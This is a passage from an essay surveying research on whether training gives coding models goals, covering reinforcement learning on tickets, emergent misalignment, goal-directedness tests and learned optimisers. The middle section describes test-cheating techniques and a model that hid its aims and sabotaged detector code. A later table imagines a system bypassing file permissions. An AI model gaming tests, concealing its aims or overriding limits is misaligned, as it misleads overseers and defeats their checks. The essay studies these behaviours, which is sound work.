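To isolate the effect of training, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and let it write a single patch. They also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same pull requests, with added reasoning written by Llama, and mixed in general coding and conversation data.

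| Model | Patches in the correct format | Tickets resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the jump from 5.4% may reflect better formatting rather than better repair skill. When the original model got the format right, its patch worked about 44% of the time, a higher rate than either trained model achieved. Those may have been the easiest tickets, so we can't conclude that training made repair worse. Comparing the two trained models is more informative. The model trained with reinforcement learning resolved 26 more of the 500 tickets, a modest advantage based on one training run of each kind.

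### Does training on tickets make a model better at other things?

Wei and colleagues also gave all three models tests that had nothing to do with tickets.

| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Writing code that uses software libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Predicting what a program will output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
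| Mathematics, strict about answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient about answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge and understanding | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The SWE-RL paper concludes that reinforcement learning on tickets taught general reasoning skills, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average at other tasks. Its results support a weaker claim. The 10-point gain in mathematics shrinks to about 3 points when the marking accepts either of two answer formats, and the apparent damage from supervised fine-tuning disappears. The score for using libraries didn't change after SWE-RL. Both kinds of training made the model better at predicting a program's output, by about the same amount.

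Still, a model that had only memorised fixes probably wouldn't improve at mathematics. Wei and colleagues noticed that after SWE-RL, the model more often questioned its first idea, tried alternatives and split problems into parts, on both tickets and mathematics problems. Those habits are useful for many kinds of task, so this is some evidence that hill-climbing on a narrow task can strengthen general abilities. It doesn't show that training on tickets can create them, because Llama could already do all these things to some degree before this training.

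The transfer results don't show whether the models want anything. Someone who learns to check her work while fixing bugs may do better in a mathematics exam without gaining a new ambition. None of these tests put an obstacle in the model's way, so they could only have detected a change in skill.

### Models that make their own bugs

SWE-RL still depended on patches written by people. A follow-up, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), removed the human tickets and patches from training and had one model play two roles. In the first role, the model introduces a bug into a working project and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. In the second, it receives the broken project and the missing parts of the tests, and tries to fix the bug.

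A repair scores +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fails. The score for making a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug fixed in some but not all attempts scores 1 − 1.8s, so a bug fixed in a tenth of attempts scores 0.82 and one fixed in half scores 0.1. A bug that is always or never fixed scores −0.8, and one that fails basic checks scores −1. The highest scores go to bugs that are very hard but possible to fix.

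If a failed repair leaves the project broken in a different way, a later exercise can start from that state. This gives the model some of the practice that imitation lacks, because it has to deal with the kind of broken code it produces itself.

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 percentage points and the score on SWE-bench Pro by 7.8. The same starting model did worse throughout when it was trained on human tickets and tests instead. The superintelligence in the title is an ambition, and the researchers call their work a first step towards it. The result is still striking, because the model got better at resolving written tickets without training on any.

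The same weights earned rewards for breaking software in one role and for mending it in the other, so training like this gives a model no consistent reason to want working software for its own sake. The model might have learned to do whatever its current role requires, in which case its goal would come from the prompt. It might also have learned to aim for a high score in both roles. The experiment did not test which of these it learned.

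In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied why self-play can be slow. They had a smaller "student" model attempt each of 63 invented bugs four times. On 50 of them, all four attempts got the same score, usually because they all failed, so comparing the attempts provided no training signal. A stronger "teacher" model fixed 17 of the 47 bugs that the student had failed to fix every time. The researchers trained the student to imitate the teacher's successful runs on bugs like these, then returned to reinforcement learning on bugs that the student could now sometimes fix.

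They tested the student on SWE-bench Pro and on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The student hadn't trained on any TerminalBench tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitating the teacher only | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play guided by the teacher | 31.7% | 17.2% |

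Imitation alone improved the model's performance on tickets but not on the unfamiliar tasks, where its score fell slightly, within the normal variation between test runs. Guided self-play improved both. This fits the idea that imitation teaches a narrower skill than practice does. It is better evidence than the mathematics results because answer format is less likely to explain the difference. But the imitation-only model also learned from a different collection of tasks, so the training method may not be the only cause.

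### Training on insecure code

Better scores reflect a change in a model's skill. Other experiments found that training on code can also change a model's disposition, including in conversations unrelated to code.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security hole that it never mentions. For the login page, such an answer might paste whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands.

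The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person could do. Some answers contained dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used another model to classify the answers. It classified about 20% of the answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, and about 6% on a broader set of questions. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

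The rate reached about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, but was around 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed almost no effect.

Three controls help to explain what caused the change:

- Some models trained on the same requests with secure answers. They showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it.
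- Others trained on insecure answers to users who had asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. They also stayed normal.
- A third group trained to comply with harmful requests. They agreed to such requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models hadn't simply lost their ability to refuse.

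The classroom control is the most revealing because the model learned to write the same kind of insecure code, and only the user's stated reason was different. So the damage came from what writing that code for that user suggested about the writer, not from the code alone.

Researchers have since reproduced the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that training strengthens a character the model could already play, as in the persona selection model. Another, from Soligo and colleagues, is that a broad change is easier for training to find. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to "write harmful answers" may take a smaller adjustment than learning to "write harmful answers, but only in code, and stay helpful everywhere else". The paper also cites Minder and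 colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples.

The objection is fair when estimating how often this happens in real products, because an ordinary ticket-to-code model is much closer to the control group trained on secure answers, which didn't show the problem. Still, the experiment shows that training on a narrow set of coding examples can change a model's behavior far outside that set.

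I'd call this a changed disposition rather than a goal, because GPT-4o still gave normal answers most of the time and the bad answers wouldn't have led to any common outcome. It sounds like someone playing a villain when it tells one person to take a dangerous dose of pills and another that AI should rule the world.

### Telling a lost skill from a changed disposition

A model may write insecure code because it has lost the ability to write secure code, not because its disposition has changed. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in coding models, found that fine-tuning on text without any code made models write more vulnerable code, even when the code still worked. Fine-tuning on toxic text made this worse. The study describes the result as misalignment, but also says that training may have eroded what the models had learned about security.

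If a model can identify the vulnerability when asked about its own code, it still has the relevant knowledge. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code described its code as insecure, although nothing in its training examples had labelled the code that way, so the model evidently hadn't lost the concept.

Training can also have good effects. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that models trained to write secure code improved on two security benchmarks that weren't part of their training. It measures the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and is secure. On one of the benchmarks, the trained models had a smaller gap than GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model that had helped supply their training material. Because the trained models are weaker programmers, their smaller gap may come from paying more attention to security,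 which would make this partly a change in disposition. It could also come from a specific skill they learned well in training.

### Models that learned to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose insecure examples deliberately, but reinforcement learning can also reward bad code by accident, because tests are imperfect. *Arctic-SWE*, a report on training research at the data company Snowflake, describes an audit of three public sets of coding tasks. In nearly a third of the tasks, the tests accepted a wrong patch. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved the trained model's results on new tickets.

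Training can also reinforce bad steps in a successful run. Many harnesses repair a badly formed command or reply with a hint. If the run then succeeds, training reinforces the bad command along with everything else. Snowflake dealt with this by ending the run at the first badly formed command and giving it a score of zero.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat on purpose. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, using either documents that described them or instructions in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where the cheats would work.

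One cheat ends the program before any test runs, with an exit code that signals success. Another returns an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against. A third changes the test software so that it reports failures as passes. On the login ticket, any of these would earn full marks while people whose logins contain stray spaces remained locked out.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at around the same point in training it began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a friendly answer. They also asked it, in a harness, to work on code for a research project on detecting cheating. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned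 to cheat.

Further training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misalignment remained in coding runs, so tests in chat alone would have missed it.

The most informative result came from telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. As with the classroom control, the model learned the same bad code, but the effect on its other behaviour depended on what the code meant in context.

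This counts against the simple view that a model comes to want whatever its training rewards. Both versions earned the same reward for the same cheats. If the sabotage had come only from wanting high scores, changing the instructions shouldn't have made so much difference.

The researchers taught the model to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so their rates don't measure how often this happens in normal training. The study most strongly supports a change in disposition, which spread from coding tests to unrelated situations. It also comes closer than the insecure-code experiment to showing a goal, because sabotaging a detector takes several steps in a real codebase, nobody asked for it, and it protects the kind of cheating the model learned.

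But the model left the detector alone in most runs, and a model that had only learned to act like an untrustworthy programmer might sabotage it occasionally without any lasting aim. To test for a lasting aim, someone would have to undo the sabotage partway through a run and see whether the model tries again in a different way.

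## Tests of goal-directed behaviour

Undoing a model's work to see whether it tries again is one version of a more general test. We pick a goal the system might have, change something that matters to that goal, and check whether the system's actions change as they would if it had that goal. We can add an obstacle, take away the usual means, or change the instructions. In the first two cases, a system with the goal should find another way to reach it if one exists. In the third case, its behaviour shows whether the goal came from the instructions.

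It also helps to change things that don't matter to the goal, such as the order of the files in the prompt. Someone who only wants people to be able to log in has no reason to write a different patch when `login.py` comes last.

### Failing to try and failing to do

A bad result can mean that a system lacks the ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. The score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed can't tell these apart, because a clumsy system scores low however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses:

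goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The models typed commands to measure and stack imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, and the instructions said that repeated measurements would help. In the simplest task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them.

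The researchers estimated how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. They first asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors of this size to the real heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measured less accurately, and whose simulated towers averaged only 16 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

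The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build those towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, so the model also had to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Three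 of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. A separate test, which resembled undoing a model's work, had the model build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed.

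A low score doesn't show that a model wants nothing. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may also have rewarded short answers. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity, just as a person may stop revising for an exam because she wants to sleep. The scores are out of date because developers have replaced all eight models, but the method still applies.

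### A wrong turn on the right map

A system can also have a goal but fail to reach it because it is mistaken about its situation, like a driver who goes to the wrong address. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by looking at a model's behaviour and internal activity together.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid that showed the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model moved one square at a time. In grids without obstacles, all its moves were on a shortest path. In the most maze-like grids, about two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit like "go right".

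The next tests added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a third grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

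Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was partly pursuing the stated goal and partly completing a familiar pattern. The locked-door test couldn't have revealed this, because the model would have fetched the key in either case.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that decode information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at finding walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded. Some of this agreement could be luck, since in an open grid one or two of the four possible moves are usually right. Still, it suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather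 than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

After the model had reasoned in text, a probe could also predict its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly only a few per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however, because routes often continue in a straight line.

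Reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. The study therefore supports describing the model as heading for the goal, but doesn't identify what inside it controls its moves.

### Which goals do models choose?

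In these experiments the researchers supplied the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals and compared the models with 175 people.

The task was a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player picked one of six potions to attempt, then chose two or four ingredients in order. The game showed only whether the recipe was right. After 144 rounds, players took a surprise test on all six potions. Nobody received extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so people who learned all of them did so mostly out of interest.

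People explored gradually, and once they knew several recipes, they often practised them in rotation. They brewed the right potion in 40% of rounds while learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while learning but worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything and was the most like people. Separate runs of the same model varied much less than different people did.

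Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition a form of reward hacking, in which the models exploited the feedback instead of learning. That seems a little harsh, because the models had no warning of a test, and repeating a known recipe was a good way to succeed in every round. A system can pursue a dull goal very effectively, and being unlike people doesn't make it less goal-directed.

The effect of menu order is stronger evidence against settled goals. Three of the five models tended to choose whichever potion came first on the menu, and Qwen3 32B favoured later ones, although a potion's position had nothing to do with its recipe. People showed no preference for the first potion. If moving a potion up the menu makes a model pursue it, the model probably had no firm preference beforehand.

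### Preferences that fit on one scale

Another way to look for goals is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and see whether its choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, could account for a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Suppose a model prefers fixing the login to adding a dark mode, and adding a dark mode to speeding up the search page. If it also prefers speeding up the search page to fixing the login, no utility function can account for its choices.

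Consistency is impressive only when there are many outcomes. With three outcomes there are eight patterns of pairwise choices, and six of them fit a consistent ranking, so a system choosing at random would pass three times out of four. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random choices would fit a consistent ranking about once in 10 million attempts.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices were highly consistent, and more so in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. Its fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back.

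Training text expresses fairly consistent attitudes. Most writers prefer saving a life to saving an object, for example, and a model that predicts their writing better should reproduce that ranking more reliably. Consistency therefore fits both the view that models merely reflect biases in their training data and the view that they don't, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presents the original result as a challenge to the first view.

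The results also depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. In the original procedure, the model had to pick one of the two outcomes, and GPT-4o seemed to value people's lives differently depending on their nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar pattern without a neutral option, but when the model could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. These answers made up 48% to 100% of the total, depending on the model.

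These results show that a forced choice can turn indifference into an apparent preference. A small bias that would otherwise never appear in a model's answers could then produce a consistent ranking. The results don't show that models have no preferences, because "depends" can be a thoughtful answer to a moral dilemma.

Even a genuine ranking isn't a behavioural want, because the model only has to name an outcome and does nothing to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. A model that says it prefers working logins may work no harder on the login ticket than on any other.

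### Whether a goal depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every test depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Someone who wins a tennis match might have wanted only to win, or to win by a wide margin. A researcher can always add another detail to the description, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions.

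Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it has goals. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese. To support this view, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network.

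The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned, so there was a fact to discover even though the classifier couldn't find it in the weights.

Their point about description is better, but we can answer much of it by changing the situation. We can offer the mouse a piece of yellow plastic, or feed it first, and see whether it still runs. Any situation in which two goals would lead to different actions is a test between them. If there is no such situation, choosing between the goals makes no difference to our predictions. We can't test every situation, so some ambiguity will remain, as it does for theories about magnets.

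Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can see whether a system persists without claiming that it has inner goals.

### Assuming what the test should show

Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, thinks many studies assume what they are supposed to test. IBM (2026) reports that he reviewed hundreds of papers and found that 57% assumed language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models have them.

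Critics object to the first figure because the survey counted some papers as assuming that models had a trait when those papers only asked whether they did. The second figure doesn't prove bias, because we would also expect a high percentage if models really had some of these traits, or if journals preferred positive results.

De Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, built a single artificial neuron inside a strategy game to show how easily people read human qualities into a machine. He used the game's map editor to make logic gates in which a goat standing on grass means 0 and a goat standing on a bridge means 1. The neuron, built from these gates, learned the rule "both inputs are 1". He also proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation, so with enough goats and time it could run a language model. The model's answers would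 be the same, but far fewer people would think that the machine understood them.

This is a good reason not to judge a system by how fluently it talks, but it doesn't count against behavioural wants, which depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. If a herd of goats ran a coding model that kept finding ways round failed tests, the whole system would have the same behavioural want as the ordinary version, though it would act much more slowly. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that consciousness shouldn't depend on how quickly a program runs.

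De Wynter also argues that experiments which start by assuming that a trait exists can't support general conclusions about it. According to the site Summarised Essays (2026), his argument is that a positive result is circular because it relies on the assumption, while a negative result is uninformative because either the hypothesis or the experiment could be at fault. He recommends recording what a system does without treating this as evidence for or against human-like traits.

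A test for behavioural wants can largely follow that advice. The researchers would write down beforehand which actions each hypothesis predicts, and then count those actions. To deal with the problem of negative results, they could give the same test to a human programmer who has promised to keep trying. If she gets round the obstacle and the model doesn't, the test can detect persistence, so the model's failure is evidence about the model.

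### A test for the login ticket

In a proposed test of this kind, the model works in a harness on a copy of the project with the login bug. The researchers instruct it to make login work for addresses that end in a space, without changing any file permissions. They run the original ticket and four altered versions many times each.

The table compares three imaginary systems. The pattern-completer writes whatever usually follows text like its input. The instruction-follower pursues the task it is given, within the limits it is given. The third system wants logins to work, regardless of its current instructions.

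| Change to the ticket | Pattern-completer | Instruction-follower | System with a persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the obvious fix: `strip()` no longer removes spaces | Writes `email.strip()`, and may write it again after the test fails | Reads the failure and removes the space in another way | Does the same as the instruction-follower |
| Break a tool: the test command prints nothing | Carries on, and may report that the tests passed | Checks the login code another way, or reports that it couldn't | Keeps looking for another way to check |
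| Make the ticket impossible: every file the fix could go in is read-only | Writes a plausible patch that never takes effect | Reports that it can't make the change, and stops | Looks for a way round the restriction, such as changing the permissions |
| Withdraw the ticket halfway and ask for a spelling correction | Probably corrects the spelling, since that usually follows such a request | Corrects the spelling and leaves the login alone | Corrects the spelling but returns to the login |

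The first two changes separate the pattern-completer from the other systems, but they can't separate an instruction-follower from a system with its own goal, because both should look for another route as long as the instructions match the goal. The last two changes make the instructions conflict with the goal.

The researchers would also need to test the model's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues did. Suppose the model can remove a space without `strip()` in 80% of attempts when that is its only task, and can find another way to check the code in 90%. If the two are independent, a model that used both abilities fully should complete a ticket that needs both in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of runs. Random commands would almost never fix the login, so a model that completes only 36% scores 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. If the model can't remove the space even when that is its only task, the researchers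 can't tell from its repeated use of `strip()` whether it was trying.

To test whether a model is pursuing a fix or responding to a function's name, researchers could add an unused function called `fix_login` that does nothing helpful. A model that calls it once and drops it after seeing the test fail may still be pursuing the fix, while one that keeps coming back to it is probably responding to the name.

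A sensible second attempt after a failed test would be hard to interpret, because the training data may include records of programmers recovering from such failures, and a model that only completes patterns could do the same. Unusual obstacles would give clearer evidence, since few records will show anyone coping with a broken `strip()`.

Trying to change the permissions isn't conclusive either, because the model may have misunderstood the restriction or treated the ticket as the more important instruction. Returning to the login after the ticket is withdrawn is better evidence, but a single return could be a lapse of attention. A lapse would be much less plausible if the researchers undid the change and repeated the new instruction, and the model then fixed the login again by a different method.

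The system might also be aiming to pass tests instead of making logins work. To check, the researchers could make the proper fix laborious, test only one address, and see whether the system writes a patch that handles only that address.

A model trained only on finished patches should behave more like the pattern-completer than one trained by reinforcement learning in a harness. Either model's behaviour after the researchers withdraw the ticket is harder to predict, because in training the actions that complete a ticket nearly always earn the reward too.

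## Evidence from inside networks

A coding model that keeps finding ways round failed tests might be comparing possible patches and choosing the one that scores best on some internal measure, or it might be following many rules that usually work. Models of either kind could behave identically in every situation researchers try, so some researchers look inside the network.

### Learned optimisers

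In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. They call such a network a "mesa-optimiser", after a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the training process, which is also an optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

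On this definition, a network can have a behavioural want without being a learned optimiser, because good rules can also produce persistence.

A learned optimiser's objective may be a proxy for the one training rewarded. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network trained in mazes where every door is red might search for red things instead of doors, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors.

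### Why training might favour search

Memorising answers takes more space as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the route through a maze has 1,000 junctions, each with a choice of left or right, so that writing it down takes 1,000 bits. A program that can find its way through any maze might take 5,000 bits. The written route is shorter for one maze, but routes for a hundred such mazes would take 100,000 bits, while the program would still take 5,000. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, so when tasks vary a lot, it should favour general search over storing a huge number of responses.

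They also give a rough formula for when search pays off. The amount of optimisation that goes into each task is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is all the optimisation that training can do, and N is the number of tasks, each needing a completely different response. The network does an amount x of searching on each task when it runs, and f(x) is what training must spend to build a network that can search that much. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of options left. Here is an example with P = 1,000 and an invented cost of f(x) = 50x, so that spending everything on search gives x = 20.

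| Number of different tasks | Bits per task without search | Bits per task with everything spent on search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One of these matters a lot for tickets, because real tickets have much in common. A rule such as "clean up user input before looking it up" can help with hundreds of them without any search.

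A ticket-to-code model also learns from the work of people who search for solutions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to model such people could reuse the same machinery to do its own searching. But hill-climbing might have trouble building that machinery. If half a search algorithm is no better than none, gradient descent has no slope to follow until most of the algorithm is in place.

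### Why search might cost too much

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, objects that the compression argument ignores how much computation a search takes. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles the list until it is in order. With ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works on a network of fixed size, so a shorter program saves nothing, and the computation used to compare bad candidates could have gone into making a better first guess.

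The argument still allows for search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. It also allows for networks that, like a thermostat, steer by feedback without comparing candidates.

In the comments, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replies that search needn't mean trying millions of candidates. People solving a hard problem spend most of their effort on smaller problems and analogies, and he counts any general method for getting from an objective to a good plan as search. The post's author wouldn't call that kind of reasoning very search-like, so they disagree partly about what "search" means. The argument that search takes too much computation is much stronger against trying every candidate than against the methods Wentworth describes.

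In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, habryka can imagine a network doing search over a full answer but finds it hard to imagine within a single run. A coding model could write down three possible causes of the login bug, check each one and pick the most likely. Much of that search would be readable in its answer. dxu replies that a network trained to copy the results of a search probably learns to look ahead internally too. Chess offers a way to check this.

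### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for showing that a model plans. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Finding information about later output in the network isn't enough. In the paper's example, a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably read later numbers from its activity, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

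Researchers test this by suppressing the representation, strengthening it, or replacing it with activity from a run on a different input (activation patching). Suppose a coding model is about to write `import re`, and its activity already represents `re.sub`, a function from the library this line loads. If suppressing the representation removes both the function and the import, the model was planning. If only the function disappears, the model may have written the import because many files start that way.

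Experiments like these could show any of four things:

- A represented future token is information about later output that researchers can read from the network's current activity.
- A plan is a representation of later output that also shapes the steps leading up to it.
- A search over plans compares several plans and chooses one by how well it scores.
- A lasting goal is a target that stays in place across many plans, so that when one fails, the system makes another for the same target.

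### Chess and Sokoban

Strong chess programs usually combine a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero without its search program. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even on its own, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

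The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who hadn't seen the rook move would have little reason to give up the knight.

Leela has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test how much each square mattered. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activity for one square with activity from the changed position.

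The square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity of the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

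Information passes between squares through components called attention heads. Each head has a table of numbers that control how much information passes between each pair of squares. In one head, the researchers set to zero the single number that lets information pass from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

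A probe also predicted the destination of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela's choice of move depends on a later move it represents, which is a plan in the sense above. However, the puzzles were ones where looking ahead helps, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

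Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers several sequences of moves, something Jenner and colleagues didn't test, and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. This is closer to search, but a learned optimiser would also have to score the sequences and choose between them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned priors, its general expectations about moves, can override look-ahead.

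This version of Leela learned by imitating games that an earlier version played using a search program. So dxu's guess seems to hold here, since a network trained to copy the results of search learned to look ahead by itself. A ticket-to-code model also imitates people who thought ahead, so training by imitation doesn't rule out planning. But Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

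Related evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bush and colleagues, who found internal states in a Sokoban-playing network that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. The network learned by reinforcement learning, so representations of future moves can also arise when there is no planner to copy.

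### Rhymes and the line break

A language model faces a similar problem when it writes a rhyming couplet, because the first line fixes the sound that the second must end on. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, a first line about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit".

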